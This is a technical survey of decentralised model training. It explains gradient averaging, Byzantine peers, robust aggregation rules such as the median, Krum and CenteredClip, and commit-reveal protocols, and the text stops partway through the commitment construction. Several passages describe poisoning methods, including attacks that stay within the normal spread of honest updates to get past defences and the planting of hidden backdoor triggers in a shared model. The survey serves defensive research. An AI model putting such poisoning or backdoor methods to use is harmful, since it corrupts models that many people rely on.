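# Decentralised training of machine-learning models with commit-reveal protocols and Byzantine-resistant aggregation

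## How untrusted machines train one model, and how they can spoil it

Decentralised training builds one machine-learning model on many computers that belong to different owners and communicate over the internet. Each participant, or peer, contributes computation. In a company's data centre, a single operator controls every machine and mainly has to worry about breakdowns. In a decentralised run, peers may know nothing about one another, and any of them can send a false result, copy another peer's result or send nothing. The other peers must still combine whatever they receive into one working model.

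Volunteer computing is older than deep learning. SETI@home used more than five million volunteer computers to search for extraterrestrial life, according to Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised training, and Folding@home used the same arrangement for molecular biology. Those projects handed out separate pieces of work, so a wrong answer spoiled only its own piece. Federated learning came next. In it, many devices train a shared model on private data that never leave them, and send back only the changes to the model. *DICE* (Lin, Xie et al., 2026) describes a branch of federated learning that uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, for coordination and payment. Open training of language models is more recent. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi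 et al., 2026) then reported a 72-billion-parameter model from a permissionless run, which anybody could join without approval. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) reported another permissionless run, in which 330 machines contributed to an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

### One training step

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Under data parallelism every peer holds a complete copy of the model and works through different data. In each step, each of the n peers draws a batch of examples and computes a gradient: a vector, with one entry per parameter, that shows how each parameter should change to lower the loss on that batch. (Strictly, the gradient points uphill and the peers subtract it.) The peers average their n gradients, and every peer applies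 the same average to its own copy:

θ_new = θ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here θ stands for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient from peer i, and γ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. All copies start equal and change by the same amount, so they stay equal. If the batches are the same size, the average equals the gradient that one machine would compute on all n batches together. Ten peers therefore process ten times as much data per step as one.

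The simplest way to average the gradients is to use a parameter server, one machine that collects them all and sends back the result, but its traffic grows with every peer that joins. Most systems instead use some form of All-Reduce, a procedure by which machines average their vectors without a central server. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) builds on a version called Butterfly All-Reduce. Each peer cuts its gradient into n slices, one for each peer. Peer 1 receives everybody's first slice, averages them and returns the result to all; peer 2 does the same with the second slice, and so on. If 16 peers train a model of 160 million parameters, each peer sends out 15 slices of 10 million numbers and later sends its own averaged slice to the 15 others, 300 million numbers in all. A separate server would have to send 2.56 billion. Butterfly All-Reduce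 avoids that load but is less secure, because every peer now handles part of everybody else's result.

Over home connections even this is too slow to do at every step. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange of gradients for a model of around a billion parameters takes tens of minutes on a residential uplink, while a step in a data centre takes less than a second. So peers talk less often. Each takes H steps on its own copy and then sends the total change:

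Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ(H)

where θ is the shared starting point and θᵢ(H) is what peer i has after H local steps. This difference is a pseudo-gradient, and the peers average and subtract it much as they would a gradient. Lidin and colleagues set H to 30. Their peers also sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to later rounds; together these measures made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Rarer messages make checking dearer, however: anyone who wants to reproduce such an update (the common word for a gradient or pseudo-gradient that a peer submits) must repeat thirty steps of training where one would have done before.

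Data parallelism also requires each peer to fit the whole model in memory, which a consumer graphics card often can't do. Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model between peers. Each peer holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its intermediate results, or activations, to a peer that holds the next stage. After the last layer produces a prediction, the peers pass gradients with respect to those activations back along the same path. The two methods are easy to combine. Avraham and colleagues, for example, split their model into seven stages and had several peers hold copies of each.

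### One false value can reverse the average

Suppose ten peers are updating a single parameter. Nine compute honestly and send 1.0, while the tenth sends −19. The average is (9 × 1.0 − 19) / 10 = −1.0, so all ten copies of the model take a step of the intended length in the opposite direction.

The same attack works with other numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the combined update is a fixed weighted sum of the submitted vectors with nonzero weights, a single participant can make it equal any vector U. For a plain average, the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of the other vectors. With n = 10 and U = −1.0, that gives −10 − 9 = −19, the value in the example. Giving the attacker a smaller weight does not help, because the attacker can scale up its vector to compensate.

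The proof assumes that the attacker knows everything the others send. Cruder attacks do not need this knowledge. In one that Gorbunov and colleagues tested, the attackers sent vectors in a common random direction, scaled up a thousandfold, which is enough to outweigh the honest gradients in any ordinary average. Such vectors are easy to detect by their length. A more careful attacker sends values that an honest peer might plausibly have sent, and several such attackers together can shift the result slightly in one direction at every step without any of them standing out.

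In distributed computing, a Byzantine peer is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, through malice or fault, and may collude with others. If b of the n peers are Byzantine, their share is δ = b/n. Averaging fails even when b = 1, however large n is.

### Ways to misbehave

The most obvious attack is to send a false gradient. The attacker can reverse the sign of the true gradient, compute one from wrongly labelled examples, or resend one from a thousand steps ago; Gorbunov and colleagues tried all of these. Under Butterfly All-Reduce, it can also submit a correct gradient and then falsify the average of the slice it handles. False aggregation affects only the slices that Byzantine peers handle, but it can move those numbers further than a false gradient can if the peers use a rule that limits the influence of each gradient.

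The defences also create openings for attack. If a system can expel cheats, a cheat can accuse honest peers, or make so many accusations that investigating them greatly slows the run. A Byzantine validator (a participant that checks or scores the work of others) can approve an accomplice's update without looking at it. Peers can also violate the protocol by withholding their data, sending it to only some peers, or announcing one vector and delivering another. These violations are hard to judge because when one peer complains that another sent it nothing, a third cannot tell which is at fault.

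Lin and colleagues add an offence with a different motive, in which a participant copies an honest participant's update to collect the reward for it. A participant may also seek the reward by sending filler instead of doing the work. Planting a backdoor, by contrast, may take real work. The attacker trains its copy of the model to behave in some unwanted way only when the input contains a secret trigger, then submits the resulting update. The attacker has good reason to want the run to succeed, because nobody will use a broken model, and ordinary quality tests may not reveal the backdoor.

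Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that in pipeline parallelism, activations pass from one stage to the next without averaging, so there are no honest values to dilute a corrupted one. The next peer computes on what it received. An error may grow from layer to layer and become large enough to notice only several stages later, in which case a monitor will flag an honest peer that only processed bad input.

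All of these get worse if one person can pose as many peers, a trick with the name Sybil attack.

### Sabotage, free-riding and faulty hardware

In practice, the remedy for a bad update depends a good deal on its cause, although the mathematical definition of a Byzantine peer does not distinguish between causes.

A saboteur wants to make the model worse overall or bad in a particular way. A saboteur can study the defence and choose the most harmful update that will still pass, so the defence has to hold in the worst case. Good average performance against known attacks is weak evidence that it will.

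A free-rider wants to be paid without doing the work. If it copies an honest update, a rule that looks for outliers won't catch it, because the copy lies among the other honest updates. But copying makes the average noisier than it would be if every peer did its own work. Suppose that four peers out of ten copy a fifth. Six peers have done the work, but one gradient now counts five times. If honest gradients are independent and equally noisy, the average is about as noisy as one from 3.3 peers (the squared weights add up to 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, and 1/0.30 is 3.3). Evidence of who did which work helps, as does a payment scheme under which copying earns nothing. Lidin and colleagues, for instance, assign each peer its own data and penalise a peer whose update improves the model more on other data than on the data it was assigned.

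Faulty hardware can spoil training without anyone intending it. Some faults are obvious because they interrupt the run. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, in which 16,384 processors suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faults in processors or memory. Silent data corruption is worse because the chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing components and manufacturing defects among its causes. In the experiments of *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), wrong values were generally rare, but some were off by large factors. A fault's initial effect on the loss does not predict its lasting damage. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), faults in the part of the network that determines which words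 are relevant to each other did more lasting harm than faults elsewhere whose effects on the loss were larger at first but then faded.

The owner of a failing graphics card has usually done nothing wrong and may not know that it is failing. Expelling that peer at the first error, or confiscating a deposit, drives away a useful contributor. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead keep a count of moderate violations. Five lead to a ban, a run of 100 clean steps takes one off the count, and only a deviation a hundred times the threshold brings immediate exclusion. A patient saboteur could exploit this leniency if nothing else limited what it could do. Simply repeating the work can also fail to catch errors, because machines with the same defect may agree on the same wrong answer. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 2019 thread on the SETI@home forum whose title refers to "flakey" graphics cards "cross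 validating, polluting the database".

### Hashes, signatures and broadcast

Most of the defences rely on three standard tools. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing one bit of a gradient changes its hash completely. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, an untrained model of about 657 million parameters that volunteers are meant to train together, comes with published hashes so that anyone who downloads the starting weights can confirm that they are intact. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anybody can check with the matching public key. It stops one peer from impersonating another. A broadcast channel ensures that if one honest peer receives a message, all the other honest peers eventually do too.

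The tools are most useful together. Gradients are far too large to broadcast, but their hashes are tiny, so a peer can broadcast a signed hash of each slice and send the slice itself only to the peer that will average it. That peer recomputes the hash and compares it with the broadcast one. If somebody signs two different hashes for the same slice, everyone will see both, and no further investigation is necessary. None of this shows that the gradient was right, because a false gradient also has a valid hash.

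### Limiting an update or checking it

There are broadly two ways to deal with an update that may be false. One is robust aggregation, which limits the update's effect by replacing the average with a rule whose result a Byzantine minority can shift only by a bounded amount. This requires no information about where an update came from, and works equally against an attack and a broken chip. However, it does not detect copying, and small shifts within the bound can add up to a large one over thousands of steps.

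The other way is to check how the update was made, by recomputing it or demanding a proof, or at least to measure whether it improves the model. Checking the computation can reveal skipped work and identify the peer responsible. But Dolatabadi and colleagues note that duplicating all the work takes half of the available machines, and that random spot checks may come too late, since some attacks damage training within a few steps. Gorbunov and colleagues combine checking with bounding the update, so that each makes up for the other's weakness. Their aggregation rule limits the harm in any one step, and random recomputation will probably catch a peer that keeps attacking.

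A checker can recompute a peer's work only if it has the data. Gorbunov and colleagues assume a public dataset from which every peer can draw any batch, which suits language models trained on public web text. Federated learning is meant to keep the data private, so a validator cannot repeat the work and has to bound the updates, score their effect or ask for a cryptographic proof.

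## Robust aggregation: combining updates so that a minority cannot steer them

A robust aggregation rule should return a vector close to the average of the honest updates. Its only input is the n vectors, because nobody knows which peers are honest. This is hard because honest updates differ from batch to batch, so an attacker can send a harmful vector that looks like an honest one. If every honest peer sent exactly the same vector, the rule could return the one sent by the majority.

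The examples here reuse the ten peers from the previous section, nine sending 1.0 and one −19, with a plain average of −1.0.

### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest rules handle each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them. The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that the peers sent for parameter j and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean discards a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

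CM(x₁, …, xₙ)ⱼ = median of (x₁)ⱼ, …, (xₙ)ⱼ

TM(x₁, …, xₙ)ⱼ = (sum of the values that remain) / ((1 − 2β)n)

The operator must set β to at least the Byzantine share δ. In the example, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 drops the −19 and one of the 1.0s, and the other eight values also average 1.0. Neither result would change if the attacker sent −19 million instead. As long as Byzantine peers are a minority, both rules return a value within the range that the honest peers sent.

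That range can still be wide, so Yin and colleagues asked how accurate the final model can be. Suppose each peer computes its gradients from N training examples of its own. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a curvature that never drops below some positive value), they showed that no algorithm can get its error below the order of

δ/√N + 1/√(nN)

The first term is the error the Byzantine peers add, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from nN examples. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median adds a term 1/N, which matters only if each peer has fewer examples than there are peers. With 100 peers, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, both terms equal 0.001, so ignoring constants, the attackers roughly double the error. Adding honest peers shrinks the second term, but the first shrinks only if δ falls or each peer gets more data.

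Handling parameters one at a time is less reliable in large models, because a vector can be close to the honest average in each of a million coordinates and still be very far from it overall when the small deviations add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is that the variance in any single direction is at most σ², the error of both rules can reach σ√(δd), where d is the number of parameters. The best possible error is σ√δ, which is a thousand times smaller for a model with a million parameters.

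### Geometric median and Krum

Other rules compare whole vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

GM(x₁, …, xₙ) = the v that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, whereas the plain average minimises the total squared distance. Every update pulls on the geometric median with the same force regardless of distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme update. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median, which is again 1.0 in the example. In higher dimensions no formula gives the point directly, so programs approximate it by computing a series of weighted averages.

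Krum instead picks one of the submitted vectors. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding peers can defeat that: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of gravity away from the honest group, and the other sends that centre of gravity and wins. Looking for the tightest group of n − b vectors would be safer, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially. Krum is a compromise. It gives each vector a score,

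s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − b − 2 vectors xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

and returns the vector with the lowest. In the example, n − b − 2 = 7. Each honest vector has seven identical neighbours and scores 0, while the −19 scores 7 × 20² = 2,800, so Krum returns 1.0.

Krum uses only one peer's update, so it discards most of the peers' work. The MultiKrum variant averages several of the best-scoring updates. Both methods require computing the distance between every pair of updates. For 1,000 peers, that means about half a million distances between vectors that may have billions of entries.

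### Failure without an attacker, and CenteredClip

The median, the geometric median and Krum all return a value from the middle of the updates. This value is close to the average only if the honest updates are spread fairly evenly around the average. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives examples of uneven spread that make these rules fail even when every peer is honest. In one, the updates follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The median is therefore too low by about a sixth at every step, and adding peers does not correct this.

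Karimireddy and colleagues also trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after removing images so that each digit was half as frequent as the one before. Sixteen machines each computed a gradient from one image at a time. Most gradients came from the two most common digits and resembled one another, so the three rules treated the rest as outliers. Accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the share of those two digits in the data. Larger batches reduce the problem by making the noise more symmetrical, but they advise particular caution with language tasks, which tend to produce rare but large gradients.

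Their alternative, CenteredClip, keeps every update but limits its pull. It starts from a guess v, measures how far each update lies from it, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves v by the average:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With τ = 1 and a starting value of v = 0, the nine honest updates each contribute +1, and the attacker's −19 is clipped to −1. These sum to 8, so averaging over the ten updates moves v to 0.8. In the second step, the honest updates contribute 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, and the attacker still contributes −1, so v moves to 0.88. The third step gives 0.888, and v converges to 8/9, where the nine honest contributions of 1/9 balance the attacker's −1.

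The result and the number of steps needed both depend heavily on the radius τ. With τ = 0.1, the result would settle at about 0.989, but reaching that value from 0 would take more than a dozen steps. With τ = 20, nothing is clipped and the rule gives the plain average, −1.0. In practice, v starts from the previous round's result, which is usually close enough that one step is sufficient. A single step is also easy to divide between machines, and Gorbunov and colleagues use a version that works without a server.

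| Rule | Result in the example | Work per round for d parameters | Byzantine peers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.0 | nd | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | about nd | fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | about nd, plus sorting | a share of up to β, with β below 1/2 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | about nd per iteration | fewer than half |
| Krum | 1.0 | about n²(d + log n) | b with 2b + 2 < n |
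| CenteredClip (τ = 1) | 0.889 | about nd per step | a share of up to 0.1 in the proof |

The last column is less comparable than it looks. For the median, "fewer than half" means only that the attackers cannot push the result arbitrarily far. The proof for CenteredClip covers a smaller share but also bounds the error. It assumes that the honest updates come independently from one distribution and that the radius suits their spread. After l steps, the expected squared distance from the honest average is then at most

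(9.7δ)ˡ · 3E₀ + 4000 · δρ²

where E₀ is the squared error of the starting guess and ρ² the expected squared distance between two honest updates, or twice their variance σ². The first term fades as the steps continue, though at δ = 0.1 it fades by only 3% a step. The second stays. Taken literally, the constant of 4,000 would at δ = 0.1 allow an error twenty times the typical distance between two honest updates, which is no protection at all. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. The useful part is the form of the bound: the lasting error vanishes when there are no attackers, and also when the honest peers agree. (In the worked example they agree perfectly, and the result still misses by 1/9, because a radius of 1 is too large for updates with no spread.)

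### The error that no rule can avoid

The form δσ² is also the best that any rule can achieve. Suppose a tenth of the peers send 10 and the rest send 0. The right answer is 0 if those peers are attackers, but 1 if everyone is honest and one batch in ten happens to contain a rare kind of example. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

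The same argument works for any share δ and any value s in place of 10. The two right answers differ by δs, so the error is at least δs/2 in at least one case. The variance σ² of the honest updates in the second case is about δs², so the squared error is at least about δσ²/4. Karimireddy and colleagues state the general result that the expected squared error of every aggregation rule is at least of order δσ², and that it has no upper bound once δ exceeds one half.

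This expression does not contain the number of peers. Averaging a thousand honest updates cuts the variance to a thousandth of a single update's, but if a tenth of the peers are Byzantine, the error stays on the order of a tenth of a single update's variance, however many peers join. Yin and colleagues obtained a better rate, but they assumed that very large gradients are rare, and the argument above depends on such gradients.

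### Attacks within the normal spread

The lower bound leaves room for an attacker who stays inconspicuous, and *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows how to exploit this. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and all send the mean plus z standard deviations. They choose z so that a few honest values probably lie even further from the mean in the same direction. With 24 attackers among 50 peers, for example, two such honest values are enough to form a majority of 26 and move the median to the attackers' value. Under a normal distribution, this gives z = 1.75. The attackers do not need to see anyone else's update, because they can estimate the mean and standard deviation from gradients they compute themselves.

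Removing outliers doesn't help, because the attackers' values are not outliers. Suppose honest values follow a normal distribution and a fifth of the peers send a value one standard deviation above the mean. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom fifths removes every honest value above the attackers' before it removes any of theirs, so almost two thirds of the values it drops from the top are honest. All the values it drops from the bottom are honest. The trimmed mean is therefore 0.31 standard deviations too high and the median 0.32, while the plain average is only 0.2 too high.

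Krum does worse. In a model with many parameters, every honest vector is off by about one standard deviation in most coordinates, in random directions. An attack vector that is off by one standard deviation in every coordinate is therefore no further from the honest vectors than they are from each other. If the attackers all send the same vector, the distances between them are zero. With ten attackers among 51 peers, Krum scores each vector by adding up the distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. Nine of these distances are zero for an attacker, so its score is about 60 units, against 78 for an honest peer, and Krum picks the attacker's vector because it has the lower score.

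Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 51 workers, a fifth of them corrupt, and z = 1. Without an attack, their network reached 59.6% accuracy. Under attack, it lost 28% of that accuracy with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 66% with Krum and 52% with Bulyan, a rule that repeatedly applies Krum and then trims. Plain averaging lost the least, but it is no use in practice because one more attacker sending a huge vector would wreck the average. With Krum, the network lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of workers were corrupt. They also used the method to plant backdoors, which need even smaller shifts.

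*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits a different gap in the usual guarantees. These guarantees limit the distance between the combined update and the true gradient, but training makes progress only if the two point in roughly the same direction, so that their inner product is positive. As training nears its end, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches remains. An error within the bound can then be larger than the gradient and reverse the direction of the update. In the paper's example, three honest peers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the model steps in the wrong direction.

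The attackers send large values on the wrong side against the median, and a small negative multiple of the honest average against Krum. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, ten of the twelve distances in an attacker's Krum score are zero because the other ten attackers send the same vector. Xie and colleagues started these attacks partway through training on CIFAR-10, with 12 of 25 workers corrupt for the median and 11 for Krum, and broke both rules. Those shares are close to the most that either rule can tolerate, so the tests show a gap in the guarantees but give little evidence of how much damage a smaller group could do.

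Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience did require the aggregate to point in the right direction, but their proof for Krum assumes a gradient much larger than the noise. By their formula, when one of ten peers is Byzantine, the length of the true gradient must be more than 4.8 times the standard deviation of a peer's whole gradient. When 11 of 25 are Byzantine, the factor is about 59. Larger batches reduce the noise, but near the end of training hardly any batch will be large enough.

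### Why momentum helps

An attacker who always sends a value one standard deviation too high looks ordinary in any single round. Over 100 rounds, an honest peer's random errors largely cancel, leaving its average off by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the attacker's average is still off by a full standard deviation. A record of each peer's updates would make the two easy to tell apart, but all the rules described so far either use only the current round or treat peers as interchangeable from one round to the next.

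Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any method whose result stays the same when the peers' updates are shuffled within each round, there is a strongly convex problem on which its error never falls below the order of δσ²/μ, however many rounds it runs. Here μ measures how sharply the loss curves. This is a worst-case result, and such methods may do better on other problems, but every rule the team tested, including CenteredClip, lost a lot of accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

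The remedy is simple. Each peer sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

(This β is unrelated to the one in the trimmed mean.) With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and if their noise is independent, the spread between honest peers falls to 23% of what it was. With β = 0.99, it falls to 7%. An attacker must then shrink its own shift by the same factor to avoid standing out. The server doesn't need to store past gradients, because each peer's message already averages them.

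Old gradients belong to old parameters, so stronger averaging requires smaller steps. With the right schedule, Karimireddy and colleagues showed, any rule that meets their definition of robustness brings the average squared gradient after T rounds down to the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

This tends to zero, so the attackers can no longer hold the model at a fixed distance from a solution, but they can still slow training. With 100 peers and δ = 0.1, the sum in the second bracket is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without attackers, so training needs about eleven times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every rule against four kinds of attack, and CenteredClip with momentum performed best in almost all the tests. Under the two attacks that hide in the noise, it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

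All of this assumes that the same peers are Byzantine throughout. If a different set could misbehave in every round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, even those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. This is not possible in a permissionless run, and an attacker who can return under a new identity escapes the record of its past behaviour.

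### Peers with different data

So far all honest peers have drawn their batches from the same data, but in federated learning they don't. If one hospital treats mainly children and another mainly the elderly, their gradients will differ however large the batches are. This difference does not average out over time, so momentum does not remove it.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that the older rules work badly when peers hold different data. If half the peers hold the value +1 and the other half −1, the mean is about 0, but the median and Krum will return one of the extremes. The paper also introduces an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine peers copy one honest peer. This gives that peer's data too much weight, and filters miss it for the same reason they miss free-riders who copy.

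In their repair, bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and applies the aggregation rule to the group averages. Because each average mixes data from several peers, the variance among the averages is lower than among the original updates by a factor of s. But one Byzantine member spoils its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise from δ to sδ. The proofs hold for a bad share after grouping of up to a quarter for Krum, and up to a half for the median and the geometric median.

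The table gives test accuracy in per cent on MNIST, with the data divided so that peers held different digits. The first two columns of results come from 20 peers with no attackers, and some digits were much rarer than others. The last two come from 25 peers, including five attackers that mimicked an honest peer. Each group had two members.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
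|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| CenteredClip | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing recovers nearly all the lost accuracy for the geometric median, but Krum remains far behind. This may be partly because five of the thirteen groups are bad, well over the quarter that the proof allows for Krum. CenteredClip does nearly as well without bucketing. Its radius is hard to set, because it should follow the spread of the honest updates, which nobody can measure directly when some updates are false. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fixed formula for the radius and found that it worked well, but left an automatic method as an open question.

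*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes replacing each update with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours before applying the rule. This also makes the inputs more alike, and it avoids random groups, which a single attacker can spoil, but it again requires computing the distances between all pairs of updates.

No such step can remove the difficulty entirely, because a peer whose update looks strange may be an attacker or may be the only one with data on some rare case. The server should ignore the update in the first case but value it in the second. Let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest peer's true gradient and the average over all honest peers. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can reduce the squared gradient below the order of δζ², however long it runs. Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues (2024) point out in *VALID* that even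 perfect detection of rule-breaking would not change this. A Byzantine peer can follow the protocol exactly on data it has chosen for the attack, and nobody can then distinguish it from an honest peer who really has such data.

A model large enough to fit everyone's data at once offers a way round the limit. Every honest gradient then approaches zero at the same point, so the honest peers increasingly agree as training proceeds, and an attacker becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence under a condition of this kind, provided that the disagreement is small relative to the average gradient. It is unclear how far that helps with large language models, which are usually trained on each text only once or a few times and do not drive the loss on it to zero. Drawing all batches at random from one public dataset avoids the problem more directly, because ζ is then zero.

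### Theory since 2025

Researchers used to prove a separate theorem for each aggregation rule. Newer work, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes, mostly relies on general conditions that several rules satisfy. One common condition requires the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average to be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, whichever n − b of the n peers are honest and whatever the other b send. A smaller κ is better, but no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). This minimum is 0.125 when one peer in ten is Byzantine and 2 when four in ten are, in which case the error may exceed the spread of the honest updates.

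Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, used this condition to settle how much of the error is avoidable. They allow the squared differences between honest peers' true gradients to average up to ζ² + B²‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the average honest gradient, so that peers may differ more while the gradient is large. If peers send plain gradients, the squared gradient levels off at the order of

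κ(σ² + ζ²) / (1 − κB²)

and with momentum the σ² disappears. They also proved matching lower bounds, so a cleverer analysis of the same two methods cannot remove what is left. The denominator has a consequence of its own. It must be positive, and since κ is at least b/(n − 2b), the share of Byzantine peers must stay below 1/(2 + B²). With B = 1 that is a third, and with B = 2 a sixth. The familiar limit of one half holds only when B is zero.

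Krum does moderately well under the new standard. *Fixing by Mixing* gives a slightly modified Krum a κ of 6(1 + b/(n − 2b)), which is 6.75 for one Byzantine peer in ten, 54 times the minimum. It would still be 6 with no Byzantine peers, because Krum returns one noisy update instead of an average. Practitioners therefore often preferred MultiKrum, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also tightened the bounds for Krum and showed that MultiKrum's bounds are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

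Earlier rules that avoided the factor √d took time that grew with the square of the number of parameters, which made them too slow for neural networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one with strong error bounds and a running time almost proportional to the size of the input. In its experiments, the rule neutralised many known poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) develops a filter that repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those furthest out along it. The server has to supply only an upper limit on b, and the filter still works when peers add noise to their updates to hide them from the server.

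Bakshi and colleagues argue that attacks are too rare to justify a robust rule, which reduces accuracy or slows training in every round. Under their VALID protocol, peers train normally and check one another's messages at the end. Each honest peer then either accepts the model or raises an alarm. After an alarm, the group can start again with a robust rule. Without attackers, training is as fast as the ordinary method. But an alarm after a long run wastes the computation, and a single persistent attacker could cause one every time. Their proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

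### Tests on language models

Most experiments still use small image classifiers. Language models are a harder test for rules that favour central values, because their gradients include rare, large ones, and they are often trained with other optimisers, such as Muon. Muon turns the momentum for each weight matrix into an update that changes the layer about equally strongly in all directions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines it with robust aggregation. Each peer sends its momentum, the server combines the messages with a robust rule, and Muon's step comes last. This order fixes the length of the step whatever the aggregation produces, so attackers can change only its direction.

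The method was tested in simulation on image models and on a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Across four attacks, with five repetitions each, the Muon version predicted the text better than versions using ordinary or normalised gradient descent. In separate controls, the Muon version also beat a tuned version of AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and the geometric median did much better than plain averaging under an attack designed against the geometric median. The theory still guarantees convergence only down to an error floor that depends on how much the peers' data differ.

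The older rules Krum, the median and the geometric median are still used interchangeably, usually after bucketing or mixing and almost always with momentum. CenteredClip is harder to swap in because its guarantee depends on a clipping radius that reflects the spread of the honest updates. The trimmed mean and the median are also used in simpler statistical models. In the simulations in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), with a tenth or a fifth of the machines corrupt, both kept the error bounded, but training fluctuated more and ended further from the result of a single trusted machine.

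Work with larger language models has started from pretrained models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2, with about 1.2 billion, to classify text, and simulates all the peers on a single workstation. Such fine-tuning is far easier than training a model from scratch, and even the larger of the two is about a sixtieth of the size of Covenant-72B. Some larger open runs use the cruder precaution of scaling all updates to a similar length before averaging them.

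## Commit-reveal: making participants fix their answers in advance

An aggregation rule's output does not depend on when each peer decided what to send, but a peer can gain by deciding late. If it waits until the others have sent their updates, it can copy one of them, and if it knows nobody will check it that round, it can cheat without risk. Commit-reveal protocols remove the advantage of waiting by making all participants first publish commitments, which are short values that fix their messages without disclosing them. Participants disclose the messages only when every commitment is in.

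A commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the message from it, and binding, so that the sender cannot later pass off a different message as the original. No scheme can guarantee both against someone with unlimited computing power. If only one message fits a commitment, such a person could find it by trying every possibility, and if several fit, a dishonest sender could find a second one and switch. Practical schemes are therefore designed to resist opponents with realistic computing power.

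### Building a commitment from a hash

Gorbunov and colleagues use a standard construction. To commit to a message xᵢ, peer i draws a long random string sᵢ, the salt, and publishes

cᵢ = h(i ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ)

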